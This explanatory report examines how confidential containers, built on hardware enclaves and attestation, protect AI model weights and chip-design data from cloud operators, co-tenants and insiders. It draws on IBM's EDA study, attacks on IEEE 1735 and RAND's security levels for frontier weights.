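# Model weight theft in shared clouds: can confidential containers keep out insiders and other tenants?

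## How does a confidential container keep the cloud operator out?

A confidential container is a software package that runs in hardware-protected memory, which the company operating the server should be unable to read. It is one form of confidential computing, which lets customers handle sensitive data on machines they do not own. IBM researchers have tested confidential containers on chip-design work, and vendors now offer them to protect AI model weights.

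Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, even without the consent of the organisation that trained it. The largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes.

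The model owner holds the rights to the weights and runs them on rented computers that the cloud provider owns and operates. End users send prompts and receive answers. Co-tenants are other customers of the same provider, whose work may run on the same server or network. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model owner wants to keep the weights from the provider and the users, the users want to keep their prompts from the model owner and the provider, and the provider wants to assure everyone that it can't see the weights or the prompts.

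### Hosts, virtual machines and containers

A cloud provider's physical server, or host, runs its own system software and a hypervisor, a program that divides the server into virtual machines. Each virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and several customers can rent virtual machines on one host. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor assigns memory to every virtual machine and can read all of that memory.

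A container image packages an application with the files it depends on. Middleton (2025) explains in *Does Confidential Computing work with Containers?* that a running container is a normal Linux process, and that the operating system hides the rest of the machine from it and can restrict its resources. Containers on the same machine share an operating system, so whoever administers it can look into any of them.

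Companies that run thousands of containers use software to start and stop them automatically, and Kubernetes is among the most popular. Its control plane, a set of administrative services, sends commands to a fleet of machines called nodes. On each node, an agent called the kubelet carries out the commands using container software such as containerd. Kubernetes manages containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together. Middleton, an Intel engineer when he wrote, points out that whoever runs a hostile control plane would have "remote code execution" on the nodes, meaning they could start any program they chose there, which is about as much power as an attacker can have.

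### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation industry body, distinguishes three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is now routine, so a model owner can keep the weight file encrypted on the provider's disks and while it moves over the provider's network. But to answer a prompt, the processor has to multiply numbers derived from the prompt by the unencrypted weights. The weights therefore sit in memory in readable form during the computation, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor can copy them.

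Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would close this gap without special hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) needs. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low, compared with medium to high for hardware protection, and adds that a typical homomorphic scheme cannot by itself ensure that the right operations took place.

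Enkrypt AI, a start-up, reduced the overhead of encryption by encrypting only selected parts of a model, such as its final layers. This design still needed hardware protection because a malicious infrastructure administrator might extract the private key. The company therefore put its key manager inside a confidential container, according to Red Hat's *Protecting your intellectual property and AI models using confidential containers*.

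### What an enclave does

A confidential container relies on a hardware enclave to keep the cloud operator out. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of memory that the processor closes to everything outside it. It should stop outsiders from reading or altering the data inside, and from altering the code that runs there. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, those outsiders could include other applications on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, and the owner of the infrastructure.

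Current processors protect an enclave's memory in two ways. They encrypt data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypt it when reading it back, so a copy of the memory contains only ciphertext. They also enforce access rules that keep the hypervisor and other programs from reading the enclave's unencrypted contents or tampering with them. Debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces could bypass both protections, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the absence of such tools among an enclave's defining properties.

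The hardware has to enforce these rules because any layer of a computer can undermine the layers above it. If a program on the host enforced them, whoever controls the host could replace the program.

A remote customer needs attestation to know whether the provider has turned these protections on. Attestation starts with a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the enclave at startup. This hash, called the "measurement", is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The hardware puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, compares the measurement with the expected value before sending anything secret.

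The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as taking place in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) excludes deployments that turn on memory protection but never check it through attestation. Without this check, data can reach a server whose protection is outdated or misconfigured, so an attacker can downgrade the server first and then steal the data.

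An enclave shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The base no longer includes the hypervisor or the host's operating system, but it still includes the processor, its firmware and every program inside the enclave. How much software runs inside depends on the kind of enclave.

### Process enclaves and confidential virtual machines

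Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process or part of one. In the model Neela (2025) describes, the developer splits an application into a trusted and an untrusted part. The untrusted part creates the enclave and calls functions inside it through a controlled gate, while the operating system has no access to the enclave's memory. The trusted computing base can be very small because it excludes even the operating system, but the developer has to adapt the application. The open-source frameworks Gramine and Occlum reduce that work by wrapping an existing program in an enclave without a rewrite, but the framework must then also be free of exploitable flaws.

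AMD's SEV-SNP (2020) and Intel's TDX (2021) instead draw the boundary around an entire virtual machine. The application runs unchanged, but the guest's operating system and utilities are also inside the boundary, and a vulnerability in any of them can expose the weights. Middleton calls process isolation "arguably" the most stringent protection of the available options. His ranking follows from the amount of code inside the boundary. It does not simply favour his employer's product over a rival's, because Intel, where he worked at the time, makes both SGX and TDX. Even so, by 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium described confidential virtual machines as the most common form of enclave.

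The trade is understandable for a model owner, because inference software is large, changes often and depends on many libraries, and rebuilding it for a process enclave with every release would be laborious. Microsoft researchers who worked on their own confidential containers said they wanted a compromise in which the trusted computing base contains only the customer's containers and an open-source operating system, and the containers run without changes.

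### The Confidential Containers project

The open-source project Confidential Containers packages this approach for Kubernetes. Red Hat, Intel, IBM and other companies began it in 2021. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, accepted the project on March 8, 2022, and promoted it to "incubating," the middle of three maturity levels, on July 8, 2026 (CNCF, *Confidential Containers*). By then its supporters included Microsoft Azure, Alibaba, AMD and NVIDIA, and CNCF (2026) reported more than 150 active contributors.

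The project builds on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in its own lightweight virtual machine. Intel's *Confidential Containers Made Easy* explains that Kata protects workloads from one another and the host from untrusted workloads, while Confidential Containers also protect the workload from untrusted infrastructure. Adding that protection took more than switching to confidential virtual machines, because under Kata, software on the host downloads and unpacks the container image and passes the files to the guest, which would expose them to the cloud operator. Confidential Containers move the download and unpacking inside the guest, and add programs there for attestation and key handling.

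The designers chose the pod as the unit of protection so that cooperating containers can communicate inside one enclave while the kubelet stays outside. They considered giving each container its own enclave, but traffic between cooperating containers would then have to leave one enclave and enter another, which requires extra encryption. They also considered putting a whole Kubernetes node in one enclave. That would bring in the kubelet and other cluster software, enlarging the trusted computing base and making it hard for a provider to manage the cluster without sharing an enclave with the customer's data.

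Middleton compares the pod with three other places where a customer could set the trust boundary, which differ mostly in how they treat the Kubernetes control plane.

| What the enclave surrounds | Example | Position of the control plane | Work for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One container | Gramine or Occlum on Intel SGX | Untrusted | Repackage the application |
| One pod | Confidential Containers | Untrusted, with limits on its commands | Adopt the adapted Kubernetes software |
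| Every pod and the control plane | Constellation, by Edgeless Systems | The customer runs it in enclaves | Operate Kubernetes |
| The nodes of a managed cluster | Confidential nodes on Azure or Google Cloud | The provider runs it, and the customer trusts it | Little more than ticking a box |

A managed cluster on confidential nodes (the last row) uses the same processors as Confidential Containers, but the provider's control plane can still run code next to the customer's data. It suits customers worried about other tenants, but does much less for a model owner who wants to keep out the provider's own administrators.

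Confidential Containers places the pod and its helper programs inside the trust boundary and treats everything else as untrusted, including the hypervisor, other pods and the control plane (Arm, *Confidential Containers*). *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*, by two of the project's maintainers, Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum (2024), also treats the kubelet and the host's container software as untrusted.

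The Kubernetes control plane can't be excluded entirely, because it has to start the pod. A program inside the guest, the Kata agent, accepts requests from a program on the host to create a container, attach storage or run a command. In an ordinary cluster, an administrator can use a command request to open a shell in a running container and copy out whatever it holds. The Kata agent checks each request against a policy inside the guest and can refuse it. NVIDIA, which publishes a reference design for running AI models this way, gives a malicious command of this kind as an example of what the policy blocks. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum leave it to users to decide which commands their workload needs, so a careless policy can still allow this access.

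### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a model owner wants to serve a model from a rented server and has set up a key broker, a service that releases decryption keys only to enclaves that pass attestation. The project packages its own key broker with an attestation service under the name Trustee. The sequence below follows Red Hat's description of the software and, for the start-up configuration, Red Hat (2026).

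1. The model owner encrypts the weight file and uploads it to the provider's storage. The key goes to the key broker, together with a policy on which enclaves may have it.
2. The owner submits the pod's specification to Kubernetes. It differs from an ordinary one in two respects: a line that selects the confidential runtime, and a block of start-up configuration containing the key broker's address, rules on which container images may run, and the policy for the Kata agent.
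3. Kubernetes picks a node, and the hypervisor there starts a confidential virtual machine. The attestation evidence will cover its firmware, kernel, kernel settings and root filesystem, and also the start-up configuration.
4. Software inside the virtual machine downloads the container image and checks its signature. If the signature is missing or invalid, the launch stops. Otherwise the inference program starts.
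5. The program fetches the encrypted weights from storage and asks for the key. An attestation agent inside the virtual machine forwards the request to the key broker.
6. The key broker answers with a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The agent obtains a hardware-signed report with the nonce embedded in it and sends the report back. Because of the nonce, nobody can pass off an old report from an honest machine as a new one.
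7. The attestation service checks the signature and the measurements, and the key broker applies the owner's policy to the result.
8. If everything matches, the key broker sends the key in encrypted form to the enclave, and the program decrypts the weights in protected memory. For large models the weights then travel on to GPUs, which need enclaves of their own.

The provider's equipment stores the weight file, carries the traffic and supplies the memory, but a host administrator who copies any of these gets ciphertext. If the administrator substitutes a guest kernel altered to write keys to disk, the measurement changes and the key broker withholds the key. The same happens if the administrator edits the start-up configuration to admit a different container image.

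The protection then depends on what the policy in step 1 requires. The project uses one generic guest image for many workloads, so the firmware and kernel measurements look the same for the model owner's pod and a stranger's. A policy that checked nothing else would release the key to any program running in a genuine, up-to-date enclave. The start-up configuration and image signatures tie the key to one particular program. Red Hat's version of Trustee comes with a restricted profile for production and a permissive one for development, in which the key broker's resource policy allows all requests. An owner who used the development profile in production would have working enclaves but no effective control over the key.

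Attestation is also limited because its measurements mostly describe the enclave as it was at launch. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that attestation will not detect a successful exploit after that. Once the vulnerability is known, the owner can change the policy so that enclaves with the flawed version no longer receive keys, but this cannot protect weights that have already leaked.

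Because the container image now unpacks into the enclave's own memory, it leaves less room there for the application. The default confidential virtual machine in Red Hat's product has 2 gigabytes of memory, and Red Hat warns that larger images will fail to start unless the user increases the memory. A model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each would need 400 gigabytes for the weights alone, which is a good reason to keep them in a separate encrypted file, as in the example, rather than in the image.

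### Unviable, not impossible

The Consortium's stated goal is to reduce the platform operator's ability to reach data and code in an enclave until that route is "not an economically or logically viable attack" during execution. It also states that there is no absolute security. The goal applies only while the data is in use, so it doesn't cover an unencrypted backup of the weights on another machine.

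A threat model states which attackers and attacks a defence is meant to stop. The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model covers attacks by any software on the host, attacks on the attestation protocol, and basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections between chips or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes long or invasive physical access, such as examining the processor with an electron microscope, and tampering during the processor's manufacture. It also excludes denial of service, because the provider can always decline to run the pod. Each chip maker decides for itself how to treat attacks that don't clearly fall in either group, especially the replay of old memory contents.

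Vendors who build on the hardware tend to promise less protection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for encrypted models on Confidential Containers lists physical attacks, without qualification, among the threats the system does not protect against. It also lists vulnerable inference code inside the pod and a compromised administrator of the key service.

NVIDIA's list and the project's self-assessment also exclude side channels, which leak information through the way a computation behaves, such as its timing or power use. The Consortium gives the example of a common cryptographic operation that multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number *n*. A simple method reads *n* in binary, doubling for each 0 and doubling then adding for each 1. If *n* is 13, or 1101 in binary, the processor does double-add, double-add, double, double-add. Someone who measures its power consumption and can tell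 the two patterns apart can work out the secret without seeing the enclave's memory, so encrypting that memory does not help. Whoever wrote the program has to prevent the leak, in this case by inserting a dummy addition for every 0.

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concluded that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. It also found that the technology is very difficult to use securely and that the software linking attestation to the delivery of secrets is still immature. The project's maintainers, quoted in CNCF's July 2026 announcement, call their software production-ready. They know it best, but they also advocate for it. The length of the sequence above somewhat supports ANSSI's finding that the technology is difficult to use.

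The Consortium concedes that the phrase "economically viable" rests on assumptions about the attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

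## What were confidential containers for chip design built to stop?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips and check them before manufacture. They describe what a chip should do in a language that resembles program code. A program called a synthesizer turns this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Other programs place each gate, route the wires and produce a layout, the geometric drawing that goes to the factory. IBM's introduction to EDA explains that engineers also use these tools to verify that the design meets the requirements of the manufacturing process.

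Many chip companies are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. In *Enabling Performant and Secure EDA as a Service in Public Clouds*, an IBM Research study, Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tested confidential containers on chip design work. They reported that fabless teams have far more business open to them than their own computers can handle. These teams' need for computing also peaks shortly before design deadlines. In *The Cost of Flexibility and Security in Cloud-Based HPC*, Ye and Dunn (2023) recommended "bursting", or renting cloud computers for those peaks.

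Cadence, one of the main EDA vendors, has 10,000 engineers who run millions of jobs a month, and it turned to IBM's cloud for extra capacity at peak times, according to *How Cadence Accelerates EDA Workflows with IBM Cloud* (Wing, 2025). *Hybrid Cloud for Chip Design* (Shah and Zhao, 2025), from its competitor Synopsys, reports that large firms rent cloud capacity mainly to get through deadline peaks, mid-size firms already do more of their work off-site, and start-ups often do all of it in the cloud.

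### What a design firm could lose

Ye and colleagues name three things that need protection on a rented server:

- **Process design kits.** A foundry gives its customers a kit of rules and component models for each manufacturing process, so that they can design chips the factory is able to make. The kit reveals a good deal about the process.
- **Third-party design blocks.** Firms license ready-made parts, known in the industry as IP cores, from vendors such as Arm. One chip can contain hundreds of them.
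- **New design data.** This includes the layouts of chips that the firm has not yet released.

Only the last of these belongs to the design firm. A leak from its rented servers would also harm the foundry and the block vendors, who had no say in the choice of cloud. Ye and Dunn put the cost of a leaked proprietary design at millions of dollars, plus lost competitiveness and damage to the brand.

### Whom the design distrusts

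Ordinary cloud encryption leaves data readable while a server works on it. Ye and colleagues also point out that the customer has to trust the provider, which has access to the keys and is usually the only party able to verify that the encryption is in place.

Their threat model therefore treats the provider and any attacker who has gained access to its infrastructure as untrusted. The study also cites other tenants on shared infrastructure as a concern, but doesn't discuss what a hostile tenant might try.

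The design firm, its engineers and the EDA tool remain trusted. This fits the study's aim of giving customers security similar to that of their own data centres. An engineer who can copy a layout at the office could also copy it from a confidential container.

### Three layers of protection

The first layer, which protects data during computation, is the Confidential Containers software itself, with each pod in its own confidential virtual machine.

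At the time, the project had not yet dealt with shared storage or traffic between pods. EDA needs both, because the many processes working on one chip read the same files and exchange pieces of the layout. On an ordinary cluster, the host opens the shared file system and passes the files to the containers, and in many clouds the hypervisor encrypts and decrypts them. Either arrangement would give the readable files to the party the enclave is supposed to exclude.

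For the storage layer, Ye and colleagues therefore added a helper container, or "sidecar", to each pod. The sidecar opens the file system from inside the enclave, decrypts the files there and shares them with the EDA tool. In the experiment, the sidecar used gocryptfs, an open-source encryption program, on top of an ordinary network file system.

Another sidecar encrypts all network traffic that leaves the confidential virtual machine. It uses mutual TLS, a form of the encryption used on the web in which both ends have to prove their identity. Only pods that belong to the same job can communicate with each other.

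None of this required changes to the EDA tool, only to the pods' configuration files.

### The experiment

The researchers tested the system on optical proximity correction, using Siemens's Calibre software. Light blurs and distorts very small patterns when a factory projects them onto silicon, so the printed shape differs from the drawn one. Optical proximity correction adjusts the drawing to compensate. The software breaks each shape into edges and corners, simulates how it will print, compares the result with the intended shape and moves the edges. It repeats this until the match is close enough or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.

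The work divides easily among many machines. A primary process cuts the layout into pieces and queues them, worker processes correct the pieces, and the primary process stitches the results together. Commercial runs typically use thousands to tens of thousands of workers. Ye and colleagues chose this job because it puts a heavy load on processors, storage and network at once. In their experience, once this tool runs in the cloud, most other digital design tools run there with little difficulty.

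The study's cluster had 29 AMD servers, one for the control plane and 28 to do the work. Each of the 28 ran two pods, and each pod had 512 gigabytes of memory and 31 Calibre processes. Across 56 pods, that gives the study's total of 1,736 processor cores. The study used version 0.7.0 of Confidential Containers, an early release of a project it describes as "still in its infancy".

The researchers ran the job in six configurations. The baseline, "bare metal", ran ordinary containers directly on the servers, without virtual machines or added protection. The table shows how much longer the other five took.

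| Configuration | Over bare metal | Over ordinary virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machines | 4.98% | – |
| Confidential virtual machines, with storage opened by the host | 8.03% | 2.91% |
| The same, with storage opened by a sidecar | 6.67% | 1.62% |
| The same, with storage encryption | 6.9% | 1.83% |
| The same, with network encryption (the complete system) | 7.13% | 2.05% |

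The study's two headline figures, 7.13% and 2.05%, compare the same run with different baselines. If a job takes 100 minutes on bare metal, it takes 104.98 minutes in ordinary virtual machines and 107.13 minutes in the complete system. That is 7.13% longer than on bare metal and 2.05% longer than in ordinary virtual machines (107.13 / 104.98 = 1.0205). The 7.13% figure is relevant to a firm that would otherwise use its own servers without virtual machines, while 2.05% is relevant to one that already rents virtual machines, because its jobs are already slowed by virtualisation.

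The 2.05% is probably somewhat low, however, because the ordinary virtual machines in the comparison still had a layer of file sharing with the host that the complete system did not. Removing that layer by moving storage into the sidecar cut the overhead from 8.03% to 6.67%. If the ordinary virtual machines had gained the same 1.36 percentage points without it, the complete system would have been about 3.4% slower than they were. The study did not test that configuration. It also doesn't say how many runs each figure is based on, which matters for differences as small as the 0.23 points that storage encryption and network encryption each added.

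Even a 3.4% overhead is modest for keeping the provider out, if the protection works. IBM benefits from a low figure because it sells cloud services to chip designers, and one of the study's authors helps maintain Confidential Containers. But the setup is described in enough detail for another group with similar servers and a Calibre licence to check the result.

### What the study did not test

The researchers did not test any attacks, such as reading a layout from the host, tampering with a pod or spying on one tenant from another. They measured the protection's overhead, and the claim that it keeps the provider out rests on AMD's hardware and the project's design.

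Ye and colleagues exclude side channels and bugs in Confidential Containers from their study's scope and leave the evaluation of attestation to future work. They argue that existing attestation methods would apply because their system doesn't change how confidential virtual machines start. That is plausible, but a deployment without attestation doesn't meet the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of confidential computing. The overhead figures also don't measure how long 56 pods would take to pass attestation and obtain their keys.

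The experiments ran only on ordinary processors, and the researchers left accelerators, AI workloads and larger clusters for later work. They say the servers support SEV-SNP but call the virtual machines "AMD SEV", the name of both the product family and its first generation, so it is unclear whether SNP was on. SNP added protection against a hypervisor that alters or rearranges a guest's memory. An administrator who controls the hypervisor would therefore have a better chance of attacking the guest if the researchers had left SNP off.

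### An earlier scheme that failed

The chip industry already had a standard for encrypting design blocks, IEEE 1735, but it was meant to stop a different attacker. It is for vendors who license a block to a customer they don't fully trust. The customer's EDA tool has to read the block, but the customer should see only what the vendor allows. AMD's *IEEE-1735 Trust Model* (2024) describes the approach as built on the concerns of the block's author.

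Under the 2014 version, the vendor encrypts the block with a random session key. It then encrypts the session key separately for each EDA tool that may open the block, using that tool's public key. The tool needs the matching private key to decrypt the session key, so the private key has to be on the customer's own computer. The standard recommended using the same private key in every copy of a tool.

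In *How Not to Protect Your IP*, Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021) extracted 13 private keys from tools made by Intel, Cadence, Lattice, Microsemi, Siemens and Xilinx. The Intel and Cadence tools took about an hour each, and the Xilinx tool, the best protected, took two weeks. Three of the six companies' tools had no noteworthy protection for their keys. The attackers needed a copy of the software and full control of the computer it ran on, both of which any customer has. Two students did the reverse engineering, and an experienced cryptographer helped with the harder schemes.

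With these keys, Speith and colleagues could read, alter and re-encrypt any protected block meant for the tools. Vendors often encrypt a block for several tools at once, so the weakest tool can expose it. The researchers warned the companies at least three months before publishing. All six acknowledged the findings and either improved their protection or began to. The researchers withheld their results on a seventh tool.

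IEEE (2023) replaced the 2014 standard with a new version whose stated purpose includes addressing security concerns about the old one. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) still describes IEEE 1735 as insufficient to prevent theft. It cites published attacks but does not test the new version.

Speith and colleagues doubted that any revision could solve the underlying problem. However well a tool protects its key, it has to hold the decrypted block in memory while it works, and whoever controls the computer can copy the block from there. They considered enclaves, but concluded that protecting the key alone would not help. The entire EDA tool would have to run inside, which they called "not desirable for performance reasons", without giving a measurement. Their examples were Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone, both older than the confidential virtual machines that IBM used. Three years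 later, IBM ran an entire EDA tool in enclaves and it took about 7% longer, so their performance objection is now much weaker, at least for this tool.

But IBM's system would not have stopped the attack on IEEE 1735. In that attack the thief is the design firm, which in IBM's system controls the enclave and can read everything in it, including blocks licensed from others. To keep the firm out, the system would have to give the block vendor a say in which enclaves receive the key and lock the firm's engineers out of the running pod. Even then, the firm would eventually receive a finished layout that contains all the information about the block. Speith and colleagues say that a determined attacker can work out the block's function from that layout, though only with considerable effort and specialist knowledge.

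They also suggested running the tool on a trusted cloud server, with the customer connecting from a simple terminal. That would keep the decrypted block off the customer's machine, but it requires trusting the cloud, which IBM's design tries to avoid. It also wouldn't suit military and critical-infrastructure projects that require computers with no outside connection.

### How chip firms protect designs in the cloud now

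Chip firms have moved sensitive work to public clouds with more conventional protection. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, described a project in which TSMC certified Siemens's EDA tools on AWS servers for use with its 2- and 3-nanometre processes. TSMC wanted a record of all activity, no unauthorised access, and above all protection for its process design kit. AWS built a closed environment, or "chamber", that blocked all network traffic except what TSMC had approved. Siemens's engineers entered through a private connection with multi-factor authentication, and software scanned every file going in or out. The project encrypted stored files and logged network activity. The results matched those from TSMC's own computers.

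AWS's description of the chamber mentions neither enclaves nor attestation. The chamber defends against outsiders and restricts what the engineers inside can do, but AWS supplies most of the controls, so its security depends on AWS being honest and uncompromised. TSMC, which owns the design kit, was apparently satisfied with that. TSMC tells customers on its *Cloud Alliance* page that its certification of cloud security "ensures data protection". The page also lists tools that TSMC has verified on Google's cloud (from Synopsys and Cadence) and on AWS (from Siemens and Ansys).

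IBM's commercial service for chip designers seems similar. Dunn, who co-wrote the confidential containers study, presented the service in July 2025. SemiWiki's *IBM Cloud* (2025), a trade-press report on the talk, refers to "high-security data protection chambers" and does not mention confidential containers, though a short report may have left them out. Cadence's *Worried About Security* (2025) answers customers' fears about the cloud by citing the company's certification under ISO/IEC 27001 and 27017. These standards cover how an organisation manages information security and do not require hardware that locks the provider out.

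Security may not be what keeps most firms from moving chip design into the cloud. Shah and Zhao call data management the biggest barrier, because transferring the huge input files by hand can take weeks. Synopsys sells a product that solves this problem, so it has a commercial interest in this ranking. Universities face more basic difficulties. *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (2025) says that maintaining the tools and design kits is a burden, and that cloud platforms for chip design are still at an early stage.

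Some researchers have looked for ways to keep the secrets off the rented server entirely. In *Principle-Guided Verilog Optimization* (2025), a small language model on the firm's own computers extracts general design principles from proprietary code. A more powerful model in the cloud then applies those principles to new designs without receiving the proprietary code.

BlindMarket uses cryptography to let a customer test a design block before buying it. The vendor does not reveal the design, and the customer does not reveal which block it chose or what property it is checking. Liu and colleagues verified 12 of 13 designs this way, without an enclave or a trusted third party. Its secrecy guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol. The method also covers only one kind of check, whereas IBM's containers can run an existing tool unchanged.

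*Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) also uses enclaves for chip design, this time to protect a language model's parameters as well as the design data. It tests models on Intel TDX and compares their speed there with their speed on unprotected processors and on systems that add a GPU. TDX offers much more protected memory than Intel's earlier enclaves, but according to the study, the largest models still pose additional challenges.

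## How does the threat to frontier model weights differ from the threat to chip designs?

In IBM's chip-design study, the untrusted parties are the cloud provider and anyone who has broken into its systems. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, has to plan for more kinds of attackers and stronger ones. The usual terms for describing that threat come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government.

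### What a thief gains

RAND concentrated on weights because they condense everything that makes a model expensive: the data, the algorithms and the computing power. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent for about every 750 words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from their structure.

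A stolen chip layout takes more work to exploit than stolen model weights. The thief has to find a foundry willing to make the chip, and the layout follows the rules of one manufacturing process. A competitor could still learn a good deal from a design or a process kit without manufacturing anything.

Stolen weights can also harm people who have no stake in the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards, such as limits on dangerous content, are in the weights themselves. Someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards with relatively little extra training and keep the model's full capabilities.

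| | Chip designs | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No typical figure published; moving the input files by hand can take weeks | About two terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each |
| Form | Layouts, netlists, process kits and licensed blocks, with several owners | Arrays of numbers, usually with one owner |
| Time spent decrypted in memory | While a job runs | As long as the model is in service |
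| Hardware | Ordinary processors in IBM's test | GPUs or other AI accelerators, plus the processors that manage them |
| Likely attackers | The cloud provider and intruders in its systems; customers who license a block | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders and states |
| Harm from one leak | Millions of dollars, lost competitiveness and damage to the brand | Loss of the training investment; use of the model without safeguards; possible harm to national security |
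| Can the owner undo a leak? | No, though the thief may still need a foundry | No, and the thief can run the model at once |

The row on attackers is based on what each field has documented. IBM's threat model doesn't rank intruders by skill, so it doesn't rule out state attackers.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and arguably a second. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

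Chip designs and model weights also differ in what has to leave the server. IBM's test job produced a corrected layout, which is itself secret and has to go back to the design firm. A server running an AI model only has to send out answers, which are tiny compared with the weights. RAND therefore recommends capping the output of systems that can reach the weights. In one of its examples, researchers may run any code on a server, but the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour.

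Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. RAND warns that a thief may not need all of that, because models still perform decently with each weight cut to four bits, or half a byte. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each answer, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these reductions leave 125 gigabytes. With a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, leaking that much would take about 36 years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

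### Five attackers and five levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access controls
- bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI
- getting at data or networks that should be out of reach, for instance through side channels or wiretaps
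- physical access, up to armed break-ins and military takeover
- the supply chain
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

A confidential container addresses only some of these threats. It does not protect a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, and it does not stop distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the first model's answers.

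RAND then defined five groups of attackers, called "operational capacities", from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5), and had experts score how feasible each attack vector was for each group. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker groups but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to counter the attacker group with the same number.

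| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where insiders, physical access and side channels enter |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | A standard cloud data centre gives enough physical protection |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Only authorised people may enter the data centre; the threat model leaves out insiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Insiders enter the threat model; guards sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices |
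| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; protection from eavesdropping and from the simplest attacks on electromagnetic emissions; no one or two people can reach the servers without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards; nobody works alone with the system; added noise and time delays against advanced side channels |

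According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Side channels were among the attacks whose feasibility they disputed most. Published evidence can't settle these disagreements, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Assessments based on public attacks will therefore tend to underestimate what states can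 do.

The RAND study's scores described what was feasible at the time, and weaker attackers may also have become more capable since 2024. Nevo, the study's first author, expects AI models to increasingly empower less-resourced attackers (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

At RAND's lower security levels, SL1 and SL2, the cloud provider is part of the defence. Its guarded data centres satisfy the physical requirements, and RAND advises small and mid-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted platforms. IBM's study instead assumes that the provider can't be trusted but the design firm's own staff can. So the threat model for weights is not simply a stricter version of the one for chip designs. A company could keep its provider out, as IBM intends, and still fall short of SL3 because one of its own engineers can copy the weights.

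### What RAND asks of confidential computing

Confidential computing first appears at SL4. RAND reported "overwhelming consensus" among its experts about its importance, though in mid-2024 it considered the technology not yet ready for production. It set three conditions for using it to protect weights:

- The enclave must protect against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stored only there.
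- The enclave must run only code that the owner has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code may output the model's answers, but never the weights, the key or anything else.

RAND noted that GPU enclaves did not meet the condition on physical attacks in 2024. NVIDIA's threat model for encrypted models on Confidential Containers still excludes such attacks.

The usual Confidential Containers set-up does not meet RAND's condition on keys, at least as worded, because the key comes from a key broker outside the enclave. Anyone who takes over the broker could obtain the key. Meeting the condition would prevent this, but a key that never leaves one enclave can't unlock the weights on a second server, and a widely used model needs many servers. In its plans for SL5, RAND leaves open the related question of whether and how protected devices should copy weights to one another.

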